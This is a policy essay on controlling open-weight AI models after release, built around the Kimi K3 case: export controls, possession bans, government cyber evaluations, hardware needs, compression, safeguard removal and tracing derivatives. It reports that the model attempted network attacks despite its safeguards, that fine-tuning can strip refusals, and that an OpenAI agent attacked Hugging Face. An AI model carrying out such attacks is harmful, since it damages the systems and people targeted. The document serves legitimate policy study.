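There is a good case for some check of this kind, because wrongly delaying a harmless model sets its developer back a few weeks, while a dangerous model that the agency wrongly lets through can't be taken back. However, the same reasoning, which Judge Warren accepted in 1979, can justify almost any delay if the government describes the danger vaguely enough, so the deadline and the burden of proof matter.

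A licensing system would also have to decide which releases to examine, because no agency could test every model on Hugging Face. A law covering only large developers would let anyone else remove an approved model's safeguards and post the result without review. But if the law covered every fine-tune, a hobbyist who trained a model to write in Welsh would have to wait for a government decision before releasing it.

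### Export controls, possession bans and the five holders

Suppose the developer in the five-holder case is American, and BIS had required a licence for its weights before they got out. The table compares the export rules with a hypothetical ban, in every country concerned, on possessing the named model or its derivatives.

| Holder | US export control, if the weights leaked and the leak does not count as publication | US export control, if the developer published them | Ban on possessing the model |
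|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Needs a licence to send its own copies abroad | None over the published weights | Must delete its copies unless it has permission to keep them for research |
| The model hub | May be exporting if people abroad can download the file | None | Must delete the file, subject to any legal protection for hosts |
| The cloud company | May need a licence to move the weights to servers abroad | None | Must delete its own copy and stop serving the model |
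| The business | Must stop storing and using them if it knows of an illegal export | None | Must delete its copy once it knows, or should know, what it has |
| The anonymous person abroad | Covered on paper, because the weights are of US origin | None | Commits a crime by keeping the file, if the police can find it |

The export columns apply only if the developer could lawfully publish the weights. If BIS had required a licence for every transfer to a foreigner, the developer might have broken the law by making the weights available for download worldwide. The developer could argue that publishing the weights took them outside the regulations. A court would then have to decide whether a single upload can be both a forbidden export and the act that ends the prohibition. BIS could avoid this argument by making an exception to the exclusion for published material, as it did for gun files.

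A possession ban would apply however the weights got out, even if the developer had gone out of business. It is also the only law here that would formally treat the business and the anonymous person alike. In practice, the business would probably delete the model within days because it has auditors, insurers and staff who might report it, while the anonymous person could keep the model hidden by renaming the file and encrypting the drive.

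## What orders achieve after copies have spread

It is easier to stop someone from running a dangerous model on rented computers than at home, where they are hard to find. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a useful test case because it is too large for almost any home computer to run well. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The company's own description, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the model in the five-holder case.

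### What evaluators found before the weights came out

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, examined Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted model. They published their results on July 23, 2026, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses on the target's computer. K3 never managed this, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

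In the other test, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

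A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, 22 of them give about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attackers would do worse against a company that noticed their failed attempts.

The evaluators tested the US models with safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore have got more help from K3 than from a more capable hosted model that refused.

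### Who could have stopped the release

Moonshot could have kept the weights private. The evaluators could only publish a warning, because neither body has the power to block a release.

The Chinese government had a better opportunity to stop K3. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) explains that every public AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. These rules apply to both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* finds that they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Officials may therefore have had the chance to stop K3 but no procedure designed to judge its hacking ability.

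The US government had no comparable power over a Chinese company publishing its own model. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of developing K3 with Nvidia chips that US export controls should have kept from it. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that the accusations also covered distillation of American models and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Even if Kratsios was right, a breach of chip controls would not let a US official order a company in China to keep its weights secret.

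The European Commission's power to request a recall under Article 93 began on August 2, six days after the weights came out.

Once the weights were public, Chinese officials could still have ordered Moonshot to remove its download page and stop its hosted service. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the Cyberspace Administration can fine, suspend or blacklist providers. It could presumably also have pressured ModelScope, a Chinese model hub. But a company in Texas that had downloaded K3 would have had no reason to obey a Chinese order.

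### The memory K3 needs

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its parameters belong to separate groups called experts. Nearly every layer has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token. Producing a token uses only 104 billion parameters, but the choice of experts keeps changing, so a fast system has to keep all the experts in memory.

If every parameter took four bits, the weights would need:

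2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB.

That would fill at least 18 chips with 80 GB of memory each (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). The real file is larger, at 1.56 TB according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which raises the minimum to 20 chips. Moonshot stores the experts in a four-bit format and most of the other parameters at 16 bits, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that compresses models. The system also needs memory for the conversation it is processing.

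One user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page described running K3 on two servers with a total of 16 Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory. Renting the chips would cost $48 an hour at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier for training. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but that advice is for companies serving many customers.

Few people own 16 data centre chips, but a criminal group could easily afford to rent them for a day. A cloud company could therefore be best placed to stop a private user of K3. It would have far less influence over the use of a model with 8 billion parameters, because at four bits each, those weights take up only 4 GB and fit on an ordinary laptop.

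### How compression weakens control over hardware

Within days, others had made K3 easier to run. Unsloth compressed it to 594 GB, or about 1.7 bits per parameter. This version's first choice for the next token matched the original's about 79% of the time, compared with about 90% for an 861 GB version. Neither match rate measures how well a compressed model would carry out a long attack, in which one wrong step can spoil the rest.

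Somebody then removed 256 of the 896 experts from each layer of Unsloth's smallest version. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 REAP640 IQ1 S GGUF* lists the new size as 441 GB, small enough for a single Mac Studio desktop computer with 512 GB of memory. MindStudio describes a way to keep all the experts by spreading an 817 GB version across four of these computers.

The company SQLite Cloud got K3 running on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. Its program keeps the most frequently used weights in memory and reads the experts from the drive as needed, according to its developers' post on Moonshot AI's page.

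The table uses the speeds these people reported. The last column shows how long each setup would take to write a million tokens. The UK and US evaluators allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on their simulated network, although much of that may have been text the model read rather than wrote.

| Setup | Version of K3 | Tokens per second | Time to write a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
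| 16 H200 chips | Original, 1.56 TB | 16.8 | 17 hours |
| Four linked Mac Studios | Compressed, 817 GB | 14.7 | 19 hours |
| One Mac Studio | Compressed, with experts removed, 441 GB | 3.0 | 4 days |
| One 64 GB laptop | Compressed, about 1.05 TB on its drive | 0.33 | 35 days |

The H200 servers also produced about 147 tokens a second in total with 54 requests running at once, enough to write a million tokens in under two hours. An attacker who wanted to try many targets at once would still prefer rented chips, but a patient one could manage without a cloud company.

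Access to cloud computing matters much less for the model in the five-holder case, because its 35 GB version fits in the memory of that 64 GB laptop.

Newer models may erode control further by doing the same work with less computing. Prices offer some evidence of this, though they are only a rough guide to the hardware a model needs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. If a developer fitted K3's abilities into 8 billion parameters, perhaps by distilling K3 itself, cloud companies could do little to stop people using them.

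### Hubs, cloud companies and business users

A hub can cut off the easiest source of the file, whether it acts on a notice or under its own rules. K3's size makes removal slightly more useful than usual, because the original takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second and anyone reposting it needs 1.56 TB of storage. People can still share it by BitTorrent.

Cloud companies differ in whether they know which models they are running. OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different hosts, offered K3 from seven providers on the day the weights came out, according to Willison. Each of those companies knew it was selling access to K3 and could stop. A company that only rents out chips may not know which model a customer has loaded. A government could require it to check customers' identities, but requiring it to inspect their files would also expose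 hospitals' and banks' private data.

A licence term that Moonshot wrote to earn money from K3 may also give the United States power over large American companies that sell access to the model. The term requires a business that hosts models for others to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the business and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12-month period. That agreement could give Moonshot the foreign interest that the 2019 executive order on technology requires, so a large American host that had signed it would find it harder than a business that merely had a copy to argue that the order didn't apply.

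Business users would probably obey a ban. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among OpenRouter's top models. A ban on K3 alone would make its users switch to another model. Banning every Chinese model would disrupt thousands of businesses, most of which have no intention of attacking anyone.

### Chips and the November 2026 rule

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that computing is the only realistic thing to control, because chips are scarce and traceable while software costs almost nothing to copy. Chip controls can also continue after a sale. Morrison Foerster explains that under the US rule of November 19, 2026, a data centre that changes how it uses its chips may need a licence even if it was not part of the original export.

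BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip controls by renting computing in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Data centres already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

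"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The user who ran K3 needed only 16. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run more than 40 copies of K3 without pushing the data centre over the threshold, provided the data centre's other customers from these countries used little. The rule also applies regardless of which model a customer runs. It is meant to limit the training of future models and does little to restrict the use of existing ones.

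Experts disagree about whether chip controls work even for training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a company statement that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake the United States, and that smuggling and distillation have helped its developers keep up. Graylin and Rosenwasser respond that the gap narrowed during three years of chip controls, and that the controls may have pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away.

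UK AISI's tests support the claim that the gap has narrowed. The institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But we can't tell from these results whether the gap would have narrowed faster without the controls.

### Would a ban disarm defenders?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants governments to ban models that fail a safety assessment, whether their weights are open or closed. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that a US ban could reach hubs such as Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and that dangerous models would then move underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as stolen credit cards. He points out that governments ban guns and child abuse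 images even though some people still get them.

MacCarthy's argument is fairly convincing for K3, since most people who wanted to run the original at full speed would need a cloud company, but less convincing for a model that fits on a laptop. A gun ban also reduces the number of guns as the police seize them, whereas anyone with one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone else.

*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, objects to a US ban on Chinese models because everyone else would remain free to use them. It also warns that a ban would harm defenders, citing Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the OpenAI agent's attack. Mishcon de Reya notes that the defenders' commercial models were restricted in the skills they needed, while OpenAI had reduced its own model's refusals for a test.

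This is good evidence against a ban on all Chinese or all open-weight models. It is weaker evidence against MacCarthy's narrower proposal, because GLM-5.2 might have passed the assessment, and a ban could exempt security teams. The exemption would have to exist before an emergency, because a company under attack can't wait three weeks for a licence to use the model.

Foreign users are a more serious problem for MacCarthy, who accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore facilities. He proposes cooperation with China and suggests making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling any model in the American market. That would give a company like Moonshot a financial reason to comply, since its licence lets it charge large American hosts. A developer that gave its model away and wanted nothing in return would have less to lose.

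### Why a corrected version is not enough

If Moonshot published a version of K3 that reliably refused to attack networks, honest businesses might install it, but other people could keep the old version or retrain the new one to remove the refusals.

Casper and colleagues conclude that a developer can at best make this kind of fine-tuning expensive. K3's size helps a little, because fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it, but as with smaller models, only one team has to do it.

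One way researchers are trying to make safeguards last longer is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. A user who wants the missing ability then has to teach it to the model, which is harder than removing a refusal. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found that it did not work.

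Filtering seems to work better for whole areas of science than for narrow topics or general attitudes, such as a willingness to refuse. It may be particularly unsuitable for hacking, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much of the same knowledge as finding one to repair. A version of K3 without knowledge of how to attack networks might also be poor at defending them.

Other methods change a model's training so that later fine-tuning has less effect or damages the model's other abilities. Amodei mentions work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as another promising approach. Developers have to use all these methods before they publish a model, because nobody can apply them to copies other people already hold.

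### Tracing derivative models

Better tracing would help officials decide which files an order covers. An investigator can compare a suspicious file with known models, looking for identical sections or patterns unlikely to arise by chance. A developer can also hide a mark in the weights, or train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, although someone who knows about the mark may be able to remove it.

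K3's derivatives vary in how hard they are to match to the original. The version with 640 experts has a different digital fingerprint from Unsloth's, but according to its page, the surviving experts are byte-for-byte identical to the originals, so an investigator could match them almost immediately. SQLite Cloud's program re-encodes every expert in a new format, so a search for identical bytes would find no matches among them. The investigator would have to convert the numbers back and look for close matches.

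These techniques are most useful on hubs, where anyone can inspect the files. A company that sells access to a derivative does not normally show its weights, so an investigator can only query the model and look for suspicious answers. Tracing helps with a copy on a private disk only after the police have found it.

### The July 2026 open-weights letter

K3's launch led to a public argument about restricting such models before release. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese developers, including sanctions. Technology companies responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI.

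The letter accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It still argues against prohibition, because defenders need models as good as their attackers', outside researchers can find faults in open models, and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument, since a closed model caused the damage and an open one helped with the response.

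However, the letter asks for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". That is a reasonable standard for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off when harm appears. With published weights, evidence of harm may emerge only after thousands of people have a copy.

Amodei replied on July 27, the day K3's weights came out. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

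He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This is a strong reason to doubt that defenders always benefit, but it doesn't prove that attackers benefit more in cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it.

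Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that use open models. Mishcon de Reya points out that a large company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, which would address much of this concern if governments set the threshold sensibly.

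Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global, with China taking part. A US law alone would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3 in China. Any power to block an American developer's release would also have to satisfy the free speech rules on prior restraint.

### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, proposes a way to decide which releases to block. In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his website, he argues that each rule should apply to whoever controls the relevant choice. Developers would be responsible for testing, hubs for showing where a file came from, product makers for what their systems can access, and users for deliberate misuse. Governments would normally let developers publish.

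Buytaert would allow a government to block publication only if it had clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions was yes:

- Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people can already use?
- Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce the danger, without just moving access to another country or website?

He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparably serious, so ordinary fraud does not count. In July 2026 he wrote that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model crossing this line, but he thought one eventually would.

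K3 would probably not have met the first condition. It was better at hacking than earlier open-weight models, but it fully succeeded only once, against a small network with no defenders. That is far too little evidence to conclude that it would make mass casualties much easier.

The answer to the second question depends on which government is asking, so the same model could pass the test for the United States and fail it for China. While Moonshot had the only copies, a Chinese order could have kept K3's weights private. An American ban on downloading K3 would have left it available nearly everywhere else.

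This part of the test also has a weakness, because a government can nearly always argue that another developer will soon publish something similar. If every government reasons this way, none will ever block a release. The test would work better if it counted delay as a benefit. UK AISI describes the months between a closed model's release and a comparable open one as preparation time for defenders. Even if a release is inevitable, delaying it by four months could let a hospital repair its network before criminals get a model that can attack it.

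Meeting Buytaert's demand for clear evidence also requires enough access to collect it. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and they had 11 days between the model's launch and the release of its weights. To apply his standard, a government would need the power to see a model earlier and to make the developer wait for the results.
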